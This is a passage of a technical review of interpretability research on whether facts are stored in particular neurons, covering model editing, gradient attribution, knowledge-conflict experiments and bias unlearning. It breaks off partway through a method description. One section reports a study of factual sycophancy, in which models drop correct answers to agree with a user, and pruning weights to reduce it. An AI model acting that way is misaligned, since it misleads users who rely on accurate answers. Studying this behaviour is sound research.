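"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of the evidence comes from ROME, a method that edits one matrix of a feed-forward layer. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital of Canada. Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

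These failures are good evidence that the edit did not change a single, general belief about Canada, but weaker evidence about where the fact is stored. A model could store "Canada, then Ottawa" and "Ottawa, then Canada" in different weights, so an edit to the first would not change the second. The grammar result is stronger evidence against the storage claim, because it suggests that the method finds neurons that raise a word's probability for any reason, factual or not.

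### Different wordings, different neurons

Researchers have built on the idea that each fact has its own fixed set of neurons. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), for example, assumes that the same neurons indicate a fact in both direct questions and questions that require reasoning. The paraphrase filter cannot test this assumption because it discards neurons that appear for only a few wordings.

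Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, left the filter out. They found the neurons for each wording of a fact separately, pooled them, and measured what share of the pool appeared for more than one wording. With an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method, 84% of facts in LLaMA3-8B fell below the consistency cutoff. The average share was 3% for these facts, 16% for the consistent ones, and about 5% overall. Two other localisation methods gave similar results, and 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2.

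Chen and colleagues also zeroed the weights of the neurons they found, to test whether the low overlap only reflected noisy scores. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, zeroing the neurons found for one wording scored 0.34 for erasing the answer to that wording and 0.04 for erasing the answer to other wordings. If the scores were pure noise, the first number should have been as low as the second. So at least some of the neurons seem to matter for a particular wording rather than for the fact.

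Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40 but did much more harm elsewhere. The score for leaving unrelated questions intact fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 105%, compared with 5% before. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons correspond to queries rather than facts, and that attention helps select the neurons used for each query.

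*Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the other localisation paper at the same conference, also measured how much knowledge neurons overlap between wordings of the same fact. For 1,000 facts in GPT-J, each in five wordings, it reports an overlap of 27.5% in the introduction and 37.3% in the results. Both figures are well above Chen and colleagues' 5%, but Huang and colleagues compared wordings in pairs and used a different model, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

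### Most neurons can move the answer

Huang and colleagues repeated the tests of zeroing and doubling with random neurons as the control.

| Result | Located neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling raised the answer's probability | 85.1% of samples | 72.3% of samples |
| Zeroing lowered the answer's probability | 72.4% of samples | 82.6% of samples |

Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the tests cannot confirm where a fact is. Their figures count only the direction of each change, so a fall from 0.600 to 0.599 counts as much as a fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The zeroing result seems to count against the located neurons, since random ones did better, but the located neurons could still have had much larger effects. Of the two groups, only Dai and colleagues reported the sizes of the changes, and they did not include random neurons, so neither experiment shows how much more a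 high-scoring neuron matters than a random one.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured how the correct answer's probability changed as they shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons up and down. A neuron's empirical gradient is the slope of the line that best fits these measurements. They counted a neuron as linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. By this standard, 92% to 97% of neurons were linear in six of the seven models, and 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. About half the slopes were positive and half negative.

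With all the neurons ranked by the size of their slopes, the running total of the slopes kept growing steadily instead of levelling off after a few neurons, so most neurons had some influence on the answer. Finding that changing a neuron changes the answer is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron stores the fact. The effects also add up, though imperfectly. When 4,096 neurons were shifted at once, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still at least 0.7 in both models tested.

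The sizes of ordinary gradients correlated at 0.961 with the sizes of the measured slopes, but the signs often disagreed until Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga reversed the gradient's sign for neurons with negative activations. A derivative should have the same sign as the slope for a small enough shift. The mismatch probably arose from how the experiment defined a shift, for instance as moving an activation away from zero rather than upwards, but the paper does not give this explanation.

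Which layers the top neurons are in also depends on how the score is defined. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou add a neuron's output to the residual stream, convert the result directly into a prediction, and score the neuron by how much this raises the log probability of the answer. The score needs no gradients and tends to be high for neurons that write the answer. These "value neurons" are in the deep layers. Yu and Ananiadou then look for "query neurons" in earlier layers that activate the value neurons.

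Changing 300 value neurons or 1,000 query neurons had a large effect on the prediction. Dai and colleagues' neurons were mostly in the top layers too, so they may be the last step in a long computation. A neuron that writes "Dublin" whenever earlier layers have computed that answer is necessary for the prediction, but the association between Ireland and Dublin is stored elsewhere.

### Successful edits in other places

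Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best in the layer where a fact is located. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already knew, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which in one example lowered the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's city from 0.923 to 0.001. Then they restored the original outputs of a few feed-forward layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

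Next, they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing a different layer each time. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. The tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, edits worked slightly less well when tracing pointed to that layer (a correlation of −0.13).

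The low correlation is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But if edits succeed almost everywhere, a successful edit in the traced layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues also tried a version of the task closer to tracing, in which the edit has to restore the correct answer to a noised prompt. Tracing results were then related to edit success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

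Hase and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, not gradients. But a perfectly accurate gradient estimate of the same patches would match the tracing results, so it would be no better at choosing a layer to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how a poor choice of edit can make a location look special. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, in a model with 1,024 attention heads. They chose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, then shifted each head's output by the average difference between its activations on true and false answers. This worked much better than the same edit at 16 random heads.

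The result changed when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location by training a small adjustment to make true answers more likely. The best edits at the chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads' output matrices, but the best edits at random heads often did too. When 24 randomly picked heads were edited one at a time, five of the edits matched the full training. At that rate, the model would have around 200 such heads.

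The first comparison favoured the chosen heads because both the choice and the edit relied on the same activation differences. The evidence for knowledge neurons has a similar problem, since Dai and colleagues select neurons by their estimated effect on an answer's probability and then test them by measuring that effect. This test can confirm that the estimate is accurate, but it cannot show that the fact is stored nowhere else.

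### What similar gradients predict

Gradients have a more direct connection to training than to storage. Suppose p is the model's score for one fact and q its score for another. A small training step that raises p moves the weights by η∇p, where ∇p is the list of p's gradients for all the weights and η is the step size. The first-order estimate of the effect on the second fact is

change in q ≈ η × (∇p · ∇q) = η × length of ∇p × length of ∇q × cos(∇p, ∇q).

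The dot product multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With two weights, let ∇p = (3, 4) and η = 0.01. The step changes the weights by 0.03 and 0.04 and raises p by 0.25. The same step raises p by 0.24 for a second fact with gradient (4, 3) and leaves it unchanged for a third with gradient (4, −3). Ranking by gradient size puts the weights in the same order for the second and third facts. Two facts can also have the same top-ranked weights without training on one affecting the other.

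In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this cosine predicts the side effects of edits. In their example, a model edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria should also say that he speaks Arabic. They calculated the cosine between the gradients of the original fact and a related one, then edited LLaMA2-7B and GPT-2 XL with ROME or a related method, MEMIT.

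The 12 correlations between the cosine and the change in the related fact ranged from 0.01 to 0.85. Both extremes come from measuring the change as the gain in the related fact's log probability divided by the gain in the edited fact's, a ratio that can become erratic when the edited fact's gain is small. When the measure was the share of sampled answers that were correct, the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. The data points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Much of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters, and the cosine may be less useful for predicting differences within each one.

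The cosine was high even where the edit logically should not carry over. After the Syrian edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar. When Qin and colleagues asked what language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria", and the edit's gradients were closer to those for that wrong answer than to those for "Arabic". Conversely, in Baichuan, a bilingual model, the cosine between English and Chinese versions of the same fact was near zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

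Qin and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation. For a small gradient step, though, the formula supports a causal reading, because the products of the two facts' gradients determine how much the step affects the second fact. The formula is only a guide for ROME and MEMIT, which calculate their edits differently and change only some of the weights. Qin and colleagues also treat gradients as a map of where the model stores each fact, but their results don't depend on that assumption. Gradients show which weights would affect a fact if changed, and that is enough to predict how training on one fact will affect another.

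### Locating weights before further training

The formula covers one small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients change along the way. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether weights located before training are still the right ones to train. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a task such as arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They compared training all the weights, only 800 located weight matrices, and 800 random matrices with the same balance between attention and feed-forward layers. To locate the matrices, they searched for a circuit, a small network of matrices and connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour on the task.

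On arithmetic, training the located matrices gave better accuracy than training everything, but not substantially better than training the random ones. The benefit seems to come mostly from training fewer weights. The preprint also separately tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove an ability.

| Trained matrices | Biology facts: forgotten | Biology facts: other ability kept | Repeating patterns: forgotten | Repeating patterns: other ability kept |
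|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Locating the matrices helped a little more with biology facts, where it beat random choice by about two percentage points on forgetting. *Navigating by Old Maps* links this to how circuits move during training. The attention parts of a circuit shifted considerably, while the feed-forward parts, which the preprint associates with factual knowledge, shifted less. Locations found earlier should therefore stay useful longer when the task depends on facts.

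To test this explanation, the researchers trained the whole model, located the circuit in the trained version, then returned to the original model and trained only the matrices in that circuit. This gave substantially better arithmetic results than using the circuit found before training, which supports the idea that the earlier circuit was out of date. However, the method is impractical because it requires training the whole model once to find which parts to train.

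The preprint also compared ways of locating matrices, and the matrices selected by gradient did markedly better on a measure of how far the circuit moves during training. This fits the first-order formula, since the first steps of training most change the weights with large gradients. But a circuit that moves less does not necessarily give better accuracy, so choosing which weights to train by gradient still needs to be tested directly against choosing them at random.

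## Evidence from conflicts between context and stored knowledge

When researchers zero a neuron and "Dublin" becomes less probable, the model may have lost a fact about Ireland, or it may be working less well in general. These are easier to tell apart when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. If an article in the prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, the answer "London" almost certainly comes from the article and "Warsaw" from training. An intervention that changes the answer from "London" to "Warsaw" has weakened the article's influence relative to that of training, whereas general damage should also produce answers like "Madrid" or nonsense.

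### How researchers build a conflict

A conflict dataset pairs questions to which the model's own answer is known with texts that support a different answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) uses such texts for six kinds of fact, including capitals and book authors. In a substitution conflict, one sentence states a false answer, and the prompt then repeats that sentence up to the point where the answer belongs. In a coherent conflict, a whole passage, often written by a model such as GPT-4, supports the false answer. Gemma-2b gave the right capital 94.1% of the time without a conflict, 15.1% after the single sentence and 1.1% after the passage.

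The stored answer can be a memorized phrase rather than a fact. In one example from the MemoTrap dataset, the model must write a quote that begins "Long absent, soon" and ends in "returned", although the proverb ends in "forgotten". The text can also be accurate and the stored answer wrong. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected questions where an accurate passage could correct a model's wrong answer. They asked each question repeatedly without the passage and kept it only if one answer came up at least half the time and two other models then agreed that this answer contradicted the passage.

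In some of these datasets, the correct answer follows the text, and in others it ignores the text. A weight that helps on one dataset can therefore hurt on another, even if it does the same thing in both.

### Strengthening neurons that respond to context

LLaMA-2-7B still gave China as the most populous country even when its prompt included the fact that India had overtaken it. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this in *IRCAN* by finding neurons that respond to the context and strengthening them.

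They first run the model on the question alone and record each neuron's activation a′. Then they add the context and record the new activation a. Keeping the context in the prompt, they move the neuron from a′ to a in 20 steps and average the gradient of p, the probability of the answer that the context supports:

score = (a − a′) × average of ∂p/∂a.

These scores are integrated gradients. The baseline is the neuron's activation without the context, whereas Dai and colleagues used zero. If the path changes one neuron at a time, as the formula implies, the score approximates the effect of an activation patch, estimating how much p would fall if only this neuron were set to its activation without the context.

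For each example, Shi and colleagues discard neurons that score below a threshold and keep at most the 20 highest-scoring ones. They count how often each neuron is kept across examples and select the 1 to 16 most frequent. They use these same neurons for every prompt, multiplying their weights by a factor between 2 and 20. They choose the number of neurons and the factor on half of each dataset and test on the other half.

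| Model on MemoTrap | Ending the prompt asks for, before and after | Familiar ending, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23.2% → 24.7% | 35.8% → 30.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5% → 56.1% | 51.0% → 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.3% → 47.8% | 53.3% → 20.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.1% → 52.2% | 46.7% → 14.3% |

In LLaMA-2-7B, familiar endings fell by 32.4 percentage points and requested endings rose by 31.6, so the neurons shifted the model from familiar endings to requested ones with almost no net loss to other endings. In Gemma-2B, familiar endings fell by 5.5 points, but requested endings rose by only 1.5.

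The gains were less consistent on multiple-choice questions, where ChatGPT had written explanations supporting a wrong option. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat chose the option the explanation supported 76.1% of the time on one dataset, up from 55.0%, but LLaMA-2-13B-Chat fell from 49.8% to 49.3% on the other. Shi and colleagues suggest that inaccuracies in the ChatGPT explanations made the right neurons harder to find.

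The experiment shows that a gradient score can find a few neurons that strongly affect which answer the model gives. It is weaker evidence that these neurons normally determine the answer, because multiplying their weights by seven, the best factor for LLaMA-2-7B, puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Zeroing the neurons is a better test of their ordinary role, and Shi and colleagues report that it gave much lower accuracy than strengthening them. But the unmodified LLaMA-2-7B gave the requested ending only 24.5% of the time, which left little room for zeroing to lower accuracy.

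Strengthening or zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy roughly unchanged, but random neurons are a weak comparison here too. The selected neurons, like the knowledge neurons, were mostly in the top layers, so some may only output an answer that earlier layers have computed.

The score also compares a prompt with its context to the question alone, the same poor control as in the example of the article about Poland. A neuron that helps with any instruction, contradictory or not, can therefore score highly. Shi and colleagues' term "context-aware" fits such a neuron, while "conflict neuron" would be inaccurate.

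Most of Shi and colleagues' results support their conclusion that the change rarely affects other abilities, but LLaMA-3-8B's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 50.7% to 36.9%, and LLaMA-2-13B's fell from 23.1% to 12.4%. In those models, the neurons or the layers that use their output are evidently also used for arithmetic.

### Muting layers that seem to carry memory

*ParamMute* takes the opposite approach and weakens the parts thought to supply the stored answer. It selects whole feed-forward layers without using gradients. For each layer, the researchers measure the share of neurons whose activation is above zero while the model produces its answer. They subtract the average share for faithful answers from the average share for unfaithful ones and pick the eight layers with the largest difference. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the difference was concentrated between layers 20 and 29.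 They then set the activations in those eight layers to zero and fine-tune the model to prefer the passage.

This ranking is correlational, as critics wrongly say gradients are, and the labels probably introduce a confounder. An answer is labeled unfaithful if the model's answer without the passage contradicts the passage. Because the passages are accurate, the faithful and unfaithful labels mostly match whether the model's memory is right or wrong. A layer might, for reasons unrelated to ignoring a passage, be more active when the model is wrong.

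Huang and colleagues followed the ranking with interventions. Silencing the selected layers made the unfaithful answers less likely, but they compared this only with the unmodified model, and damaging almost any layer could have the same effect. Their comparison of complete systems is more informative. The table below shows averages over six question-answering datasets, and every row except the first includes a change to the model.

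| Change to the model | Recall of the passage's answer | Recall of the memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Selected layers silenced, then fine-tuning | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Random layers silenced, then fine-tuning | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| "Knowledge-related" weights suppressed, then fine-tuning | 68.7% | 6.7% |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all the improvement in following the passage. Silencing the selected layers as well reduces memorised answers by another 0.8 points, while silencing random layers does slight harm, so the choice of layers matters a little. The result in the last row, for Lee and colleagues' gradient score SNIP, fell between those for the selected and random layers. But SNIP was also used to suppress a different kind of component, so the comparison does not show whether gradients or activations are a better basis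 for selection.

Silencing the eight layers without fine-tuning also raised the model's perplexity on the correct answer from 7.35 to 46.89 when the prompt included the passage. Perplexity should not rise like this if the layers supplied only memorised answers, since the passage contained the correct answer.

### Which weights make a model give in to its user

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, provide the most thorough test of a gradient ranking on knowledge conflicts. They study factual sycophancy, in which a model that can give the right answer abandons it because the user believes something else. Most researchers explain this as an attempt to win the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues suspect that it is part of a broader tendency to revise answers based on whatever is in the prompt.

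Recent models that resist the user also seem to resist good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the same answer from a source described as reliable 27% of the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Two tendencies can occur together without depending on the same weights, so the researchers looked for weights that affect both in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

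Their method is called Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning, or B-TAP. It gives each weight w two scores, both built from the first-order estimate of what removing the weight does to the loss ℓ on a response:

pruning score = average of (−w × ∂ℓ/∂w) over examples of the unwanted behaviour,

preservation score = average of abs(w × ∂ℓ/∂w) over examples of behaviour to keep.

A positive pruning score predicts that removing the weight will make the sycophantic response less likely. The preservation score ignores the sign because a large change in either direction could spoil an ordinary answer.

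Suppose weights A, B and C have pruning scores of +5, +3 and −5, and A also has one of the highest preservation scores. B-TAP zeroes B. It keeps A to protect other abilities, and keeps C because removing it should make the model give in more often.

In each weight matrix, Shapira and colleagues protect the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. They convert the pruning scores of the remaining weights into percentile ranks within the matrix, pool the ranks from all attention and feed-forward matrices, and zero the 1,000 top-ranked weights at once. Because the ranks are computed within each matrix, the locations of the selected weights are poor evidence about which layers matter, as they are when each matrix has its own cutoff.

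The pruning set has 512 examples, half from a dataset of common-sense questions and half from a dataset of school science questions. In half of the examples the user endorses a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is", and in the other half the user only doubts the right one. The remark appears next to the question in half of the examples and after the model's answer in the rest. Both models had to answer every question correctly without the remark, and each model's set includes only cases where that model gave in to it. The preservation set has 256 neutral questions from the same two datasets and 256 general instructions. Neither set includes claims from sources other than the user, or correct remarks by the user.

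The random control zeroes 1,000 other weights. To choose them, Shapira and colleagues divide each matrix's weights into ten groups by size and randomly draw as many from each group as B-TAP selected. The table gives the share of questions on which the model's answer followed the context instead of its stored knowledge.

| Test | Llama: original, pruned, random | Qwen: original, pruned, random |
|---|---|---|
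| New questions, same wording | 57.4%, 37.5%, 57.4% | 51.3%, 29.4%, 50.8% |
| New dataset, same wording | 58.9%, 39.0%, 58.9% | 52.4%, 31.7%, 52.4% |
| User objects after the model's answer | 84.7%, 48.6%, 84.7% | 38.1%, 14.8%, 37.9% |
| User gives a reason for the wrong option | 89.7%, 55.4%, 89.3% | 72.1%, 45.5%, 72.6% |

Pruning random weights had almost no effect, so the result isn't explained by the number of weights pruned, their size, or which matrix they were in. Pruning the selected weights also reduced capitulation under forms of pressure that weren't used to select them, so it is unlikely that these weights only detect a few phrases. They are far from the whole explanation, however, because pruning them prevented only about a third of Llama's capitulations and two fifths of Qwen's on new questions in the original wording.

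The models kept most of their other abilities. Llama's accuracy went from 57.0% to 57.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 62.4% to 61.6% on open trivia questions. Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU and 3.7 on one programming test; random pruning caused neither loss. Datta and colleagues wrecked a model by zeroing 0.5 weights per million, a larger share than the 1,000 weights pruned here, which are between 0.1 and 0.2 per million. Protecting weights with high preservation scores may also explain part of the difference, since a weight that the whole model relies on should have a high score.

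A system prompt that told Llama to consider whether the user was right reduced capitulations to 21.8%, further than pruning did. But it also cut MMLU accuracy to 35.9%, so pruning was more selective.

### What else the 1,000 weights were doing

The researchers then kept the same weights at zero and attributed the claims to a professor, a textbook, a tool's result or another source described as reliable, instead of to the user. They measured how much each claim changed the log-odds of the answer it asserted. A shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds by about 460, and a shift of 2.86 by about 17.

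| Who makes the claim | Llama: original → pruned | Qwen: original → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| User, false claim | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| User, true claim | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Reliable source, false claim | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source, true claim | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

The true claims appeared only on questions the model had got wrong, so the last row measures useful corrections. In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of these corrections by 53%, but reduced the influence of the user's false claims by only 35%. By this measure, pruning did Llama more harm than good. The result was better in Qwen, where corrections lost 25% of their influence and false claims lost 42%. The rows cover different questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but corrections clearly had less influence after pruning in both models.

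Pruning changed Llama less when the source doubted an answer without naming another. A reliable source that doubted a correct answer lowered that answer's log-odds by 4.24 before pruning and 3.68 after. In Qwen, pruning reduced this drop from 22.61 to 13.43.

After pruning, the log-odds fell and the models also changed their answers less often in nearly every condition, for both users and sources. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor could explain only the fall in log-odds, because it would leave the models' choices the same. The table has no column for random pruning, but random pruning hardly affected deference to users, so it seems unlikely to explain a fall of this size for sources.

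A model could also stop following claims in its prompt because it had become worse at using the prompt in general. Shapira and colleagues tested this by replacing category names such as "positive" with arbitrary labels such as "foo", so that the model had to infer their meaning from a few examples in the prompt. Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on film reviews and from 42% to 43% on news topics, differences that are within noise for tests of 100 questions each.

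The weights also don't seem to make the models agreeable in general. With pruning, the share of flattering feedback on users' work went from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. The researchers found no consistent sign that flattery and deference to false claims share a mechanism.

### What rests on the gradient and what on the ablation

B-TAP uses gradients only to choose which weights to remove. The finding that the chosen 1,000 weights matter for both sycophancy and useful updating comes from setting them to zero and examining the model's answers, so it would hold even if the gradient scores were poor estimates of each weight's effect. Shapira and colleagues warn that the scores leave out interactions between weights that are removed together.

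The ablation is evidence about the 1,000 weights as a set. Some of them may contribute nothing, and other weights that B-TAP missed may be just as important. The ablation also tests only whether the set is necessary for part of the behaviour. No experiment tested whether putting these weights into a model that lacks sycophancy would produce it.

A separate result comes from the gradient alone. The researchers repeated the selection with 512 examples in which only reliable sources made claims, and compared the two lists of 1,000 weights.

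| Lists compared | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, with examples drawn afresh | 84.7% shared | 69.9% shared |
| Sycophancy and reliable sources | 38.8% shared | 30.2% shared |
| Sycophancy and open trivia questions | 1.0% shared | 0.7% shared |

Two random lists would share almost no weights. The first row shows how much the selection varies when the behaviour stays the same, which limits the overlap we could expect between different behaviours. The overlap in the second row is a little under half of that limit. Many weights therefore rank high for both behaviours, and many rank high for only one.

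Part of this overlap may come from the question format, since both lists come from multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, whereas the trivia questions have open answers. Weights involved in switching from one letter to another could appear on both lists without having much to do with evidence. The preservation set removes some of these weights because it includes neutral multiple-choice questions, but it has no cases where the model changes its answer. Zeroing only the shared weights, and then only the unshared ones, would show whether the shared weights are responsible for both behaviours.

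The study's main conclusion, that the two behaviours share some of their weights, is well supported, but some weights may still be specific to sycophancy. Every example in the pruning set contains a claim about the answer, while the neutral questions in the preservation set contain none. A weight that processes claims from any source therefore distinguishes the two sets, so B-TAP could select it for pruning. Leaving corrections out of the preservation set was right for a fair test of transfer. Someone who wanted to remove sycophancy and keep useful updating would include them, and the experiment does not show how much sycophancy pruning could then remove.

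### Heads that change sides

An earlier pruning method assumed that some attention heads draw on the prompt ("context heads") and others on stored knowledge ("memory heads"). If so, one could rank the heads once and use that ranking for any conflict between the two sources. Li and colleagues tested the assumption without gradients, by zeroing heads and measuring the probabilities of the prompt-based and memory-based answers.

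The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context's answer in substitution conflicts about capitals. The last two columns are averages over the two kinds of conflict.

| Head in Gemma | Change in substitution conflicts | Change in coherent conflicts | Signed average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.11 | 0.11 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.12 | 0.12 |
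| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

Two of the four heads switch between supporting the context's answer and supporting the stored one when a persuasive passage replaces the false sentence. Li and colleagues describe this as context heads turning into memory heads. Their results suggest the labels should be swapped, since a head whose removal helps the context's answer must have been working against that answer. The heads reverse their effect whichever labels are used, but the finding covers only four heads in one model and one kind of fact.

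Removing larger components also tends to have opposite effects in different settings. The researchers zeroed each attention module, feed-forward layer and whole layer in turn. Removing nearly any of them made the true answer less likely on a clean prompt and more likely after a persuasive passage. Across the 26 layers, removal raised the probability of the true answer in all three settings for only 6 attention modules, 1 feed-forward layer and no whole layers.

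A perfectly accurate gradient score would reproduce these reversals, because removal really causes them. The problem is how the scores are summarized, as it is for weights whose scores cancel across prompts. In the table, head 3 in layer 9 ranks last by signed average and first by average absolute score. Ranking on one type of conflict would avoid this problem, but the ranking could be wrong for another type.

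Removing one head can also change what another head does. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the true answer's probability in persuasive passages, then removed more of them in that order. The probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and 0.24 with three, then fell to 0.14 with ten.

They explain this with a small transformer that has one head in each of two layers and learns two tasks: recalling facts, and repeating whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The second head handles both tasks, but it can find the word to repeat only with information from the first head. Suppose that on a conflict prompt the second head adds 6 to the logit of the context's answer and 2 to that of the stored answer. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the way softmax redistributes attention.)

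| Removed | Context's answer | Stored answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| First head | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Second head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either head alone lowers the difference, so both look like context heads. But once the first is gone, the second supports only the stored answer, so removing it too raises the difference. The separate effects of −6 and −4 predict a difference of −6 after removing both, but the actual difference is 0.

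Li and colleagues also prove that ordinary training produces a second head of this kind in a simplified version of this model. A head with two roles is therefore not necessarily an accident or a measurement error.

Their remedy, JuICE, runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of the chosen heads while each still has the role that the researchers measured. The second run adds or subtracts scaled copies of those outputs. In the example, removing the first head gives logits of 0 and 2, and subtracting the second head's saved output of 6 and 2 leaves −6 and 0. The difference is now −6, as predicted from the separate effects.

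JuICE also selects only heads that help in every type of conflict. With heads chosen on four examples about capitals, it raised Gemma's accuracy after persuasive passages from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over all six kinds of fact. A version that ran the model only once reached 52.7%. These results suggest that a ranking can transfer if it keeps only parts with a stable role and the intervention does not disturb that role.

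### When both answers come from training

In a conflict within memory, both answers come from the model's stored knowledge rather than the prompt. Pham and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, so the source of each answer is known. The biographies covered 2,000 people, half of whom had contradictory versions. The researchers trained four models on the full set and a counterpart of each without the contradictions. They also made similar pairs of models using real facts from the DynamicQA dataset.

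The researchers ranked attention heads by how much each head's output directly raised the logit of each of the two answers, and took the top 30 heads for each answer. They then zeroed the top heads for the answer the model had given and counted how often the model switched to the other answer. In a second version, they first excluded any head that ranked high for both answers.

| Model | Invented facts: all 30 heads → one-sided heads only | Real facts: all 30 heads → one-sided heads only |
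|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 64.6% → 66.9% | 43.4% → 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% → 84.0% | 46.2% → 40.9% |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6% → 99.4% | 51.6% → 51.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% → 81.7% | 33.1% → 20.3% |

For invented facts, removing fewer heads changed more answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, an average of 7.5 of the 30 heads supported only one of the two answers, and zeroing just those worked almost twice as well as zeroing all 30. The other heads supported both answers, so removing them also weakened the answer meant to replace the original. A ranking for one answer cannot show which heads are shared, because a shared head can rank first for both answers.

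Dropping the shared heads did not help with real facts. Fewer one-sided heads remained, about five in Llama-3.2-1B, and zeroing them changed slightly fewer answers than zeroing all 30. Pham and colleagues suggest that few heads support only one of the two answers because real names appear throughout the original training data. Tests on invented biographies are therefore more likely to find separable parts than tests on real facts.

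They also looked for one set of heads that would work for every conflict. They took the heads that ranked near the top in at least half of the cases and patched them, replacing their outputs with the twin model's. In Llama-3.2-1B, 27 heads qualified, and patching them changed 46.9% of answers about invented facts, compared with 80.5% for 30 heads chosen separately for each fact. For real facts, the figures were 29.3% and 52.6%. Since the two sets are nearly the same size in this model, much of the effect evidently depends on heads that matter for some facts and not for others. A better search might still find a shared circuit, and the experiments did not test the feed-forward layers, where knowledge neurons are supposed to be.

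## Evidence from studies of gender and social bias

A model's answer usually shows which source it used in a knowledge conflict, but not in a case of bias, because the model writes the same "he" whether it relies on a word's meaning, as with "king", or on a stereotype, as with "physician". Researchers who want to remove the stereotype but keep the meaning need to know whether the two are entangled, meaning that the same weights serve both.

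### Contrasting "he" with "she"

Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, introduced partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU). It ranks groups of weights by comparing the gradients of two demographic terms, then retrains only the top-ranked groups. They developed it for masked language models such as BERT, which fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence. The procedure has five steps:

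1. Take 240 pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, a professor misses a talk because "he" or "she" was preparing a keynote.
2. Hide the pronoun and compute the gradients of the probabilities of "he" and "she" with respect to all the weights.
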